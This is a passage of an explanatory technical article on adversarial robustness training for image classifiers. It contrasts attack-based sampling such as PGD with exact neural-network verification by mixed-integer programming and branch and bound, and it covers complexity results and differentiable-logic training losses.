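# Sampling versus exact search in adversarial robustness training, and how well gradient-sign attacks cover the perturbation space

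## What does "for every perturbation" mean when a network is trained?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving the right answer when someone makes small changes to its input. Image classifiers often lack it. A network that labels nearly every test picture correctly may mislabel most of the same pictures after changes too faint for a person to notice. Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial examples. Robustness training tries to fix this weakness by having the network learn from altered inputs. The goal is for the network to withstand every change up to a certain size, but there are infinitely many such changes, and a training algorithm has time to try only a handful per picture. Some algorithms choose these changes at random, and most use the gradient of the network's error to find them. Exact procedures can determine whether any allowed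 change would cause a mistake, but they are too slow to run at each step of training.

### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers x, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and returns one score for each class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1, and the classifier returns ten scores.

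A neural network computes these scores in layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before and passes them through a simple nonlinear function. Very often this is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as relu(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network made only of weighted sums and ReLUs is piecewise linear, meaning the input space splits into regions and each score follows a straight-line formula within a region. The slopes can change abruptly at the borders.

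Training sets the weights, θ, using a measure of error called the loss, L(θ, x, y), where y is the correct class. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1 and takes minus the logarithm of the probability for the correct class. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6.

The gradient of the loss shows how fast the loss changes as each variable changes. A training algorithm uses the gradient with respect to the weights to adjust them in the direction that reduces the error. An attacker can instead use the gradient with respect to the input to find which way to shift each pixel to increase the error.

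### Robustness as a formula

Let δ be a perturbation, a list of changes added to x. The perturbation set S contains every δ that the specification allows, and it is usually an l-infinity ball. The l-infinity norm of δ is the largest absolute value among its entries, so the ball of radius ε (epsilon) contains every δ whose entries all lie between −ε and ε. With ε = 0.1, all the pixels may change at once, each by up to a tenth of the range from black to white. This ball is a cube in shape, and Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, call it an ε-cube. For images, they keep only the part where the pixel values remain valid. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, adopted the ball as a convenient stand-in for changes that do not matter to a person, and left better notions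 of visual similarity to future research.

The margin m(δ) is the score of the correct class at x + δ minus the highest score of any other class there. A network is locally robust at x if

for every δ in S: m(δ) ≥ 0.

The words "for every" are the universal quantifier. The formula is false exactly when its negation is true:

there exists a δ in S with m(δ) < 0.

Such a δ is called a violation, or counterexample. Since δ = 0 belongs to S, an input the network already gets wrong also counts as a violation.

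Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write network properties such as robustness in the form "for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))", where P is a condition on the input and Q is a condition on the output. A counterexample is an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q. They conclude that a network cannot learn robustness from data alone, because "for all x" includes inputs outside the data set. More photographs of the same kind do not help much, because the missing inputs are artificial neighbours of photographs.

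Researchers use different conditions for Q. The margin condition above is classification robustness. Another common choice, standard robustness, requires the network's output to stay within a fixed distance of its output at x, regardless of class. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) show in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* that a network can satisfy one property and violate the other. If its confidence in the correct class falls from 51% to 49%, the output barely changes but the prediction can flip, which violates only classification robustness. If its confidence rises from 51% to 91%, the prediction stays the same but the output changes a lot, which can violate standard robustness. Robustness percentages measured for one property therefore do not carry over to the other.

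A formula is either true or false, which is of little use to gradient descent. Two networks whose lowest margins are 0.001 and −0.001 behave almost identically, yet the formula is true for one and false for the other. *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (Capucci, Atkey and colleagues, 2026) takes this mismatch as a reason to build graded logics for verification. The margin already supplies a grade. "For every δ, m(δ) ≥ 0" holds exactly when the minimum of m over S is at least zero, and the value of that minimum measures how comfortably the formula holds or how badly it fails. Logicians have long used the same translation. In Gödel logic, which allows degrees of truth, "for every" becomes an infimum (a greatest lower bound) and "there exists" becomes a supremum, as *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) notes.

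### The training objective: an average of maxima

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of L(θ, x, y).

Robustness training puts a maximum inside the average. In the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, the objective is

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The part in brackets is the inner maximisation, a search around one training input for the perturbation with the highest loss. It expresses "for every perturbation" numerically, because an upper bound on the maximum loss holds for every δ in S. For example, if the largest cross-entropy loss over S is below log 2, about 0.69, the correct class has a probability above one half at every allowed perturbation. Its margin over every other class then stays positive, so the network is locally robust at x. The converse holds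 only for two classes, because with more classes the correct class can lead with a probability below one half, such as 0.3 with ten classes.

The order of the two operations also matters. The maximum is inside the minimum, so the attacker moves second and picks δ with full knowledge of the weights, as the tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* explains. Each weight update therefore changes the inner problem, and a worst perturbation found for earlier weights may be harmless to the current network. One pass over MNIST's 60,000 training images involves 60,000 separate maximisations.

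Random sampling can estimate the average in this objective, but it cannot estimate the maximum in the same way. The mean loss over n randomly drawn training images typically differs from the true average by an amount proportional to 1/√n, however many pixels the images have, provided the spread of the losses is limited. Missing a rare image does little damage because it contributes little to the average, so training can use small batches.

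A very small region of S can determine the maximum loss while barely affecting the average. Suppose that the loss is low throughout S except in a region that fills one millionth of its volume, where the loss is higher by 5. That region raises the average loss over S by 0.000005 and the maximum by 5. The highest loss among n sampled perturbations is a lower bound on the true maximum, but the sampled values alone don't limit how far below the maximum it can be. Bounding the gap requires more information, such as a limit on how fast the loss can change between nearby points.

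Mądry and colleagues note that a small worst-case loss would guarantee that no allowed perturbation fools the network, but that nobody can be certain a given attack has found the worst perturbation. The loss an attack finds is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so training to minimise it does not automatically provide the guarantee.

### Exact search and attacks

Exact search, or complete verification, finds a violation if one exists and otherwise proves that none does. An attack, or falsifier, is a fast search that can find violations but cannot prove their absence. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is an attack that takes a single step along the signs of the input gradient, and projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps. *From adversarial examples to training robust models* sorts methods by what they reveal about the inner maximum: local search such as PGD gives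 a lower bound, exact search gives the exact value, and convex relaxation gives a reliable upper bound that may be far too high.

Anyone can check a claimed violation by running the network once on the perturbed input, but no single run can confirm that there are no violations. The rules of the annual competition for verification tools reflect this difference, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Each task describes a counterexample, and a tool proves the property by showing that nothing fits the description. When two tools disagree, the organisers accept the reported violation only if the tool that reported it supplies a valid counterexample. The entry for PyRAT, one of the competing tools, describes it as complete for ReLU networks, meaning that it always reaches a true or false result "given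 enough time". In practice, the competition and other users set time limits, so "unknown" is a common third outcome.

### Three ways to measure robustness

Casadio and colleagues turned these distinctions into three measures, each an average over the inputs of a data set.

- **Constraint satisfaction** is the share of inputs at which the formula holds for every allowed perturbation. Measuring it takes a verifier.
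- **Constraint security** is the share of inputs at which a particular attack fails to find a violation.
- **Constraint accuracy** is the share of uniformly random points of the perturbation set that pass, averaged over the inputs.

An input that satisfies the constraint withstands every attack and passes at every random point, so constraint security and constraint accuracy are each at least as high as constraint satisfaction on the same inputs. Either of the two can be higher than the other, because a random draw can hit a violation that an attack has missed. DL2, an earlier system that translates logical constraints into loss terms, used "constraint accuracy" for what Casadio and colleagues call constraint security. Much of the machine-learning literature reports robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack, which is constraint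 security for classification robustness.

The measures can differ greatly on a single network. Flinkow and colleagues trained an MNIST classifier in the ordinary way to 99.3% accuracy and tested it for standard robustness with ε = 0.3. They found that 85.64% of random points passed, but only 0.49% of the points that PGD chose did. Casadio and colleagues found that all random points passed for standard robustness, while the exact verifier Marabou could prove that property for only one of 200 clothing images (0.5%) on a network without robustness training.

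Security figures can mislead just as badly when the attack is weak. In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (2026), Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues trained small MNIST networks for classification robustness at ε = 0.2 and applied all three measures. One set of networks used Gödel logic to turn the formula into a loss:

| Test | Share that passed |
|---|---|
| Random points | 95.3% |
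| PGD on the loss used in training | 94.7% |
| PGD on a different loss | 0.3% |
| Proof by Marabou | 0.0% |

The figures are means over five training runs. Marabou was run on a random subset of the test images, and 0.4% of cases were still undecided after 30 seconds. Both attacks were PGD and searched the same cube, but they tried to increase different losses. Under Gödel logic the gradient vanishes as soon as the constraint holds, so an attack that starts from a correctly classified image has no gradient to follow. The 94.7% therefore reflected that attack much more than the networks.

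### A network with one input

All of these definitions fit on a network small enough to work through by hand. Let the perturbation have a single coordinate d, let the perturbation set be the interval from −1 to 1, and let the margin be

m(d) = 1 − d − 3 relu(d − 0.25) + 8 relu(d − 0.5).

The margin m(d) consists of three straight pieces. On the interval, 1 − d equals 2 − relu(d + 1), so a ReLU network with one hidden layer of three ReLUs computes the margin exactly. Of the two classes, the correct one has the score m(d) and the other always has the score 0.

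| Range of d | Slope | Margin at the left end | Margin at the right end |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0.25 | −1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | −4 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 to 1 | +4 | −0.25 | 1.75 |

The unperturbed input, d = 0, has a margin of 1, and both ends of the interval are safe, with m(−1) = 2 and m(1) = 1.75. But the margin is negative between d = 0.4375 and d = 0.5625, with a minimum of −0.25 at d = 0.5. With two classes the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), which rises as the margin falls, so d = 0.5 is also the solution of the inner maximisation. The loss there is 0.83, compared with 0.31 at the unperturbed input, 0.13 at d = −1 and 0.16 at d = 1. The formula "for every d between −1 and 1, m(d) ≥ 0" is false, and d = 0.5 is a counterexample.

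## How does exact search settle the question, and why is it too slow for training?

The worst perturbation in the one-input example is easy to find because the margin has only three straight pieces. An image classifier's margin is also made of straight pieces, but it can have more than any computer could list. Exact search relies on this structure. It divides the perturbation set into parts, and for each part it either computes the lowest margin or shows that the part contains no violation.

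### Fixing each ReLU on or off

A ReLU is "on" when it passes its input through and "off" when it outputs zero. If every ReLU stays in one state, the network reduces to a linear formula. Each state is also a linear condition, since "on" requires a certain weighted sum to be at least zero and "off" requires it to be at most zero. Finding the lowest margin for one fixed set of states is therefore a linear program, a problem of minimising a linear formula subject to linear inequalities. Standard software can solve linear programs with many thousands of variables.

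The example network has three ReLUs. The one that computes relu(d + 1) is on throughout the interval from −1 to 1, because d + 1 is never negative there. The other two can each be on or off, which gives four combinations:

| relu(d − 0.25) | relu(d − 0.5) | Range of d | Margin | Lowest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | −1 to 0.25 | 1 − d | 0.75, at d = 0.25 |
| on | off | 0.25 to 0.5 | 1.75 − 4d | −0.25, at d = 0.5 |
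| on | on | 0.5 to 1 | 4d − 2.25 | −0.25, at d = 0.5 |
| off | on | none | | |

The last combination is impossible, because d would have to be at most 0.25 and at least 0.5. The lowest margin over the three feasible cases is −0.25, so the network is not robust. If all three minima had been zero or higher, the same calculation would have proved robustness, because the three cases together cover every d in the interval.

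With k ReLUs that can switch, there are up to 2^k combinations. Twenty such ReLUs give about a million, and 100 give more than 10^30. Geometry rules out many of them, as it did in the example. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper limit on the number of linear pieces. For a network with D inputs and ℓ layers, ℓ − 1 of them hidden with at most n ReLUs each, the number is at most of the order n^((ℓ−1)D). With one or two inputs and few layers, a computer can go through all the pieces. With the 784 inputs of an MNIST image, the exponent is at least 784, so the limit is too large to guarantee that such a search is practical.

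### Writing a ReLU as a set of inequalities

A solver can avoid listing the cases if it can reason about many of them together. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, wrote the whole verification problem as a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose that a ReLU has input z and output y, and that z always lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it. The encoding adds a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

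- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

If a = 0, the first and third inequalities force y to be 0, and the second then requires z to be at most 0, so the ReLU is off. If a = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z, and the first requires z to be at least 0, so the ReLU is on. The remaining inequalities only repeat that z lies between l and u.

A ReLU whose input cannot change sign needs no such variable. If l ≥ 0 it is always on, and if u ≤ 0 it is always off. Tjeng and colleagues call these ReLUs stable and the rest unstable. Only unstable ReLUs count towards k, so good bounds reduce the number of cases before the search begins. The quickest way to get bounds is interval arithmetic, which assumes that every term in a weighted sum takes its worst value at once. Solving a linear program for each bound takes longer but gives a narrower range. Tjeng and colleagues used linear programs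 only for ReLUs that were still unstable under the interval arithmetic bounds.

Bounds had a large effect on running time. On one small MNIST network, the solver took an average of 3.52 seconds per image. Replacing l and u in the encoding with −M and M, where M is the larger of |l| and |u|, raised the average to 4,598 seconds. Most of the extra time went into computing bounds.

### Branch and bound

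The whole-number variables make the program hard to solve. Letting a take any value between 0 and 1, a step called relaxation, leaves an ordinary linear program. The four inequalities then allow every point (z, y) in a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), and the true ReLU is two sides of that triangle. The relaxed program allows every point the exact program allows and more, so its lowest margin is never higher than the true one. If the relaxed minimum is at least zero, the network is robust.

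In the example, the input of relu(d − 0.25) ranges from −1.25 to 0.75, and the upper side of its triangle is the line 0.375(d + 1). The margin subtracts three times this ReLU and adds eight times relu(d − 0.5), so the relaxed program raises the first to that line and lowers the second to its true value. The relaxed minimum is −1.1875, at d = 0.5, below the true minimum of −0.25. A negative bound doesn't prove that a violation exists, but running the real network at d = 0.5 gives a margin of −0.25, which is a violation, so the search can stop.

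A robust network takes more work. Add 0.5 to the margin everywhere, so that its true minimum is 0.25. The relaxed minimum is now −0.6875, and no violation exists to be found. Branch and bound deals with this by splitting the problem on one unstable ReLU, here relu(d − 0.25):

1. With this ReLU off, d is at most 0.25. The other ReLU must then be off as well, and the margin is 1.5 − d, which is at least 1.25.
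2. With this ReLU on, its output is exactly d − 0.25 and it no longer needs a triangle. The new relaxed minimum is 0.25.

Both bounds are positive, so the proof is complete after one split, and the solver doesn't need to separate the second and third rows of the table. In a larger network, the solver repeatedly computes a bound for each part, discards the parts whose bound is at least zero, and splits the others again. In the worst case it fixes every unstable ReLU, which makes the relaxation exact, so the method always reaches an answer but can take exponential time.

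On the small MNIST network above, an average of 121 ReLUs per image were unstable, which allows up to 2.7 × 10^36 combinations. The solver visited an average of 1.9 nodes of its search tree, and none for at least half of the images.

### The main families of solvers

Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex in 2017. It comes from research on satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), where programs decide whether logical formulas containing arithmetic can be satisfied. Reluplex extends the simplex method for linear programs to ReLUs, and splits a ReLU into its two states only when it cannot satisfy the constraints otherwise. Its successor is Marabou. NeuralSAT, a newer tool also from SMT research, records combinations of states that turn out to be impossible and avoids similar ones later.

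The mixed-integer approach of Tjeng and colleagues was roughly 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest perturbation that changes a network's classification on MNIST. It also handled a network with 107,496 ReLUs for the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, reaching its 1,200-second time limit on 0.31% of the images.

The strongest current tool is α,β-CROWN (alpha-beta-CROWN), which mostly avoids general-purpose solvers. It won the 2026 competition for verification tools (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*) and had also won the year before. It combines branch and bound with linear bound propagation, which puts one straight line above each unstable ReLU and one below, then combines the lines layer by layer into one linear lower bound on the margin. A single formula gives the minimum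 of a linear function over a cube, and the rest is matrix multiplication, which graphics processors (GPUs) do very fast.

The line below a ReLU can have any slope α between 0 and 1, and the choice matters. In the example (without the added 0.5), replacing relu(d − 0.5) by the line α(d − 0.5) gives this lower bound on the margin:

−0.125 − 4α + (8α − 2.125)d

With α = 0, its minimum over the interval is −2.25, and with α = 1 it is −10. The best choice, α ≈ 0.27, makes the coefficient of d zero and gives −1.1875, the same bound as the linear program. α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent. The β part adds the on and off decisions from branching to the same calculation. For smaller networks, the tool can also pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver.

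Most other leading tools combine similar methods. Vibecheck, which came second in 2026, uses bound propagation, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on a GPU. PyRAT, which came third, splits the input range for small problems and the ReLUs for large ones.

### What makes a network slow to verify

The total number of ReLUs is a poor guide to solving time. Tjeng and colleagues measured the following averages on MNIST with ε = 0.1, using eight processor cores:

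| Network | How it was trained | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | guaranteed bound | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional | PGD attacks | 4,804 | 546 | 135.7 s |
| Large convolutional | guaranteed bound | 48,064 | 312 | 46.3 s |
| Two hidden layers of 200 | PGD attacks | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s |
| One hidden layer of 500 | guaranteed bound (another method) | 500 | 298 | 312.4 s |

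The first two networks have the same architecture, yet exact search takes almost forty times as long on one as on the other. The last network has about a hundredth as many ReLUs as the large convolutional one and a similar number of unstable ReLUs, but the search takes nearly seven times as long. This difference probably has to do with how many of the nine wrong digits simple bounds could rule out, which was an average of 6.9 for the large convolutional network and none for the last one. The solver ran out of time on about 16% of the test images for the last network.

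Relusplitter, a benchmark in the 2026 competition, isolates the effect of unstable ReLUs. It uses networks rewritten to have more unstable ReLUs while computing exactly the same function. The rewriting doesn't change whether the property holds, but it makes verification harder.

### What the hardness results imply

Better software cannot fully remove the difficulty, because deciding whether a violation exists is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which someone can check a "yes" quickly when given the right evidence. This problem is in NP because a violation is easy to check, and it is NP-hard because every problem in NP can be translated efficiently into it. The opposite question, whether a network is robust, is coNP-hard.

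One such translation starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. The formula is a list of clauses, each with three variables or their negations, and at least one part of every clause must be true. Let each variable be a network input between 0 and 1. For the clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", add the ReLU

relu(x₂ − x₁ − x₃).

Each clause of the 3-SAT formula has a ReLU that, for inputs of 0 and 1, outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of these ReLUs, so it reaches 1 only when every clause holds. The second output is the sum of relu(xᵢ) − relu(2xᵢ − 1) over all variables. Each term is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between, so this output is positive if any input lies strictly between 0 and 1. If a violation is defined as a first output of at least 1 and a second output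 of at most 0, the network has a violation exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that was fast on all networks would therefore also be fast on all 3-SAT formulas. The competition includes 100 problems of this type, half with a solution and half without, to test whether the tools give correct answers.

Verification is hard even for networks with only one hidden layer, like this one. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that it is coNP-hard for such networks even with a single output. Katz and colleagues had already shown this for deep networks. Froese and colleagues prove that even approximating a network's highest output within any fixed factor is NP-hard.

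NP-hardness implies that no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, unless P = NP. Particular networks can still be easy to verify, and several in the table above are easy on average. For some problems, the hard cases disappear when the data contain a little random noise, which is the usual explanation for the speed of the simplex method. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) argues that noise on the weights does not have this effect on exact verification.

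Some published results went further and relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) for some fixed c > 0, where n is the number of variables. In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the hypothesis is false. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new algorithm solves 3-SAT in time

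2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))),

apart from a polynomial factor. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains a separate refutation. Both come with computer-checked proofs.

The NP-hardness of verification still stands, because it depends only on translations such as the one above. The time bounds that Froese and colleagues derived from the hypothesis have lost their support:

- For a fixed number of layers, verification needs time n^(Ω(D)), meaning that the exponent grows at least in proportion to the number of inputs.
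- For a fixed number of inputs, it needs time n^(Ω(ℓ)), with an exponent that grows with the number of layers.
- Going through all the linear pieces one by one is essentially the best possible method.

These statements may still be true because, as Fortnow points out, a false hypothesis can have true consequences. Part of the argument also survives. Froese and colleagues translated a clique problem, which asks for k mutually connected points in a graph, into a network whose number of inputs is proportional to k, so a much faster verifier for networks with few inputs would still give a much faster algorithm for that problem. Their paper also contains W-hardness results, which make it unlikely that the number of inputs affects only a constant factor in the running time. Those results rest on a weaker assumption that the refutation leaves open.

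The refutation has no obvious practical use for verifiers. The new algorithm does not speed up every problem in NP, because translating a problem into 3-SAT can add too many variables. The saving is also tiny at realistic sizes. If we ignore the unknown constant, the factor log log n / √(log n) is about 0.97 for a million variables.

### Network sizes and time limits in 2026

The 2026 competition had 3,618 problems, and the time limits averaged about two and a half minutes per problem. These are some of the benchmarks:

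| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 1,200 s on average |

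The limits are partly due to a rule that a benchmark should take no more than six hours in total. The ACAS Xu problems originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished. VGG-16's size, 138 million parameters, also makes the state of the art look better than it is, because some of the VGG-16 problems let only a single pixel change.

Another benchmark shows more clearly how often exact search fails to finish. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with methods designed to make robustness easier to prove, and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. Of the 60,000 searches, 2,994 (5%) timed out at the limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The rate ranged from 1.3% to 14.3% across the classifiers, with the highest for a wide network on CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255. The unfinished searches alone used about 35 days of computing time. Ladner and colleagues include a warning from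 the benchmark that complete verification is becoming a major bottleneck for research on provably robust networks.

Even a finished search is exact only up to rounding. Most proofs assume real-number arithmetic, but networks run with limited precision, so a margin very close to zero can change sign from one computer to another. In 2026 the organisers stopped accepting counterexamples slightly outside the perturbation set. They still gave full points when an output missed the required condition by at most 0.0001, but no longer used such a result as evidence against another tool's proof.

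### The cost inside a training loop

A verifier can stop once it finds a violation or proves that none exists, but the inner maximisation in training requires the worst perturbation, even around an image where the network is already robust. The solver therefore has to continue until its best lower bound on the margin meets the lowest margin it has found. Because the cross-entropy loss is not piecewise linear, a mixed-integer solver would typically minimise the margin instead. With more than two classes, the perturbation with the lowest margin need not have the highest loss.

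Even if each exact search took only one second, 100 passes over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would require 5 million searches and take 58 days. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, timed complete runs of PGD training on CIFAR-10, using an 18-layer residual network and 100 passes over 49,000 images. A run took 6,954 seconds, or just under two hours, which is about 1.4 milliseconds per image on each pass, including the attack and the weight update. At one second per search, exact search would take roughly 700 times as long as the PGD run. Exact search on the small CIFAR-10 network that Tjeng and colleagues tested took 22.4 seconds per image, and at that rate the 5 million searches would take about three and a half years.

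Searches for different images are independent, so 128 machines could handle a batch of 128 images in parallel. But the weights cannot change until the slowest search is done, which limits the speedup. If 5% of searches hit a limit of 1,000 seconds, as in Kaulen's tests, and timeouts are independent, 99.9% of batches contain at least one timeout. Training for 100 passes, or about 39,000 batches, would therefore still take around 450 days.

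Saving the answers from one pass for the next doesn't solve the problem, because each answer applies to only one set of weights. If an update changes the coefficient 3 in the example network to 1.9, the margin at d = 0.5 rises from −0.25 to 0.025, and the network becomes robust. If a later update changes the coefficient to 2.1, the margin there falls to −0.025, and the proof for 1.9 no longer applies. An old violation is quick to recheck, but renewing a proof usually takes another search, because the bounds l and u inside the network depend on the weights. If the lowest margin is proved to be 0.25, the network stays robust after any update that changes the margin by less than 0.25 at every allowed perturbation. But confirming that the change is this small requires proving another "for every" statement, and with batches of 128, the weights change about 390 times before training returns to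 the same image.

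## How do training algorithms replace the quantifier with a choice of points?

Instead of running an exact search at every weight update, training algorithms evaluate the network at a few points. Robustness is one of many properties that people train for in this way, and researchers call the general method property-driven training. It starts from a formula "for every x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))" and makes three replacements:

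- The condition P becomes a region of inputs to search.
- The condition Q becomes a penalty, a number that falls as the outputs get closer to satisfying Q.
- The words "for every" become a rule for choosing points in the region.

### From a formula to a loss

In *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, Flinkow and colleagues illustrate the translation with ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision avoidance system. One of its properties covers an intruder that is far away and much slower than the aircraft. P requires the intruder to be at least 55,947.691 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while the aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. The two remaining inputs, both angles, can take any value in their normal range. These bounds form a hyper-rectangle, a box with a lower and upper limit for each coordinate. An "and" in P translates to the intersection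 of two regions, an "or" to their union, and a "not" to the complement of a region.

Q requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be lower than at least one of the other four scores, which is an "or" of four comparisons.

To turn such a condition into a penalty, researchers use a differentiable logic, a set of rules that replaces comparisons and connectives with arithmetic. DL2, from 2019, was one of the first designed for neural networks. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, list its main rules:

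- "a ≤ b" becomes max(a − b, 0).
- "A and B" becomes the sum of the two penalties.
- "A or B" becomes their product.

A penalty of zero means "true". Suppose the correct class has a score of 2 and two other classes have scores of 2.5 and 2.1. The penalty for requiring the correct class to match or exceed both is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. The penalty for requiring it to match or exceed one "or" the other is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. If the correct score rises to 2.2, the second penalty drops to zero, because only one of the two comparisons has to be true.

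The penalty then joins the ordinary loss in a single objective:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ α L(θ, x, y) + β · maximum over x′ in H of q(θ, x′, y) ].

H is the region that replaces P, q is the penalty that replaces Q, and α and β weight the two terms. The robustness objective of Mądry and colleagues is the case where α = 0, β = 1, H is a ball around x, and q is the cross-entropy loss.

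The first term is essential for some properties. For example, a network that gives the same output for every input has perfect standard robustness but is useless. Casadio and colleagues set α = 1 and β = 0.2 by hand. In their 2026 experiments, Flinkow and colleagues instead rescale the penalty during training so that its gradient with respect to the weights is half as long as that of the ordinary loss.

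Accuracy usually still falls somewhat. Flinkow and colleagues report that on MNIST, training with DL2 raised the share of PGD's points that passed the test for standard robustness from 0.49% to 92.38%, but lowered accuracy from 99.30% to 96.96%. Training with a fuzzy logic, which uses truth values between 0 and 1, reached nearly the same pass rate (92.18%) but lowered accuracy to 86.27%.

### The property and the sampling method are separate choices

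In all these systems, the maximum over H is only a goal. A sampling method supplies the points used in training, either at random or by running an attack, for example. Casadio and colleagues point out that the choice of sampling method is independent of the choice of property. An engineer can train for standard robustness with random points or with PGD, and can use PGD for any property that has a suitable penalty.

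Their own experiments show how much the property matters when the sampling method stays the same. They trained small networks with DL2 penalties for three properties, always using PGD to choose the points, and had Marabou check 200 test images per data set for standard robustness:

| Property used in training | Proved for clothing images | Proved for traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 0.0% |
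| Strong classification robustness | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Standard robustness | 65.8% | 24.0% |
| Lipschitz robustness | 100.0% | 97.0% |

Strong classification robustness requires the output for the correct class to stay above a threshold, here 0.52. Lipschitz robustness limits the change in the output to a constant times the change in the input. With a constant of 10 and a radius of 0.1, the output could change by at most 1, whereas the test for standard robustness allowed a change of 10. The networks in the last row were therefore trained for a limit ten times as strict as the one in the test, which probably explains much of their success. Marabou could not prove Lipschitz robustness for any image on any of the networks.

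The two choices are fully independent only when the points are random. A gradient attack picks points by following the penalty's gradient upward, so a penalty with poor gradients also makes the sampling worse. This happened with the Gödel networks, which seemed robust only under attacks on their own loss.

### Combining penalties from several points

A training algorithm that tests several points around the same input needs a rule for combining their penalties into one number. For the earlier one-input network, testing d = −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 gives margins of 2, 1.5, 1, −0.25 and 1.75. If the penalty is the margin with its sign reversed, so that a positive penalty is a violation, the five penalties are −2, −1.5, −1, 0.25 and −1.75.

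One option between the mean and the maximum is the soft maximum, (1/p) log(e^(p·q₁) + … + e^(p·qₙ)), which approaches the maximum as p grows. The rules give the following results:

| Rule | Combined penalty | Weight of d = 0.5 in the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.20 | 20% |
| Soft maximum, p = 1 | 0.78 | 59% |
| Soft maximum, p = 10 | 0.25 | over 99.9% |
| Maximum | 0.25 | 100% |

The mean is well below zero despite the violation. A safe network with a margin of 1 at all five points would have a mean penalty of −1, which is higher than the −1.20 of the network with the violation. Minimising the mean would therefore favour the network with the violation, while minimising the maximum would favour the safe one.

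DL2's penalties can't cancel out like this, because they are never negative. They would be 0, 0, 0, 0.25 and 0. But averaging them still reduces the penalty for the one violation from 0.25 to 0.05.

Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images to the data set, amounts to using the mean. Casadio and colleagues added two copies of each image, so each copy counted as much as the original. Training with PGD usually uses the maximum, keeping only the worst point found. The maximum concentrates on the violation but gives no weight to any other point, even one that is almost as bad. The soft maximum gives every point some influence.

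Unlike the mean and the maximum of the sampled penalties, the soft maximum can exceed the true maximum over the region, by up to (log n)/p for n points. In the example, the soft maximum at p = 1 is 0.78, while the true maximum is 0.25. It is still not a safe upper bound, because a violation between the sampled points doesn't affect it. If d = 0.5 is not sampled, the soft maximum of the other four penalties at p = 1 is −0.11, which is below the true maximum.

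Capucci and colleagues suggest treating these rules as versions of a single quantifier with a parameter p that controls its softness. The average over the training data would have p = 1, and the maximum over perturbations would have p = ∞. They leave this theory to future work.

### Taking the gradient at the worst point

The weights need a gradient, but the inner maximum is the result of a search, and the worst point can move whenever the weights change. Danskin's theorem, which John Danskin published in the 1960s, shows when an algorithm can ignore this movement. Let

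V(θ) = maximum over δ in S of L(θ, δ).

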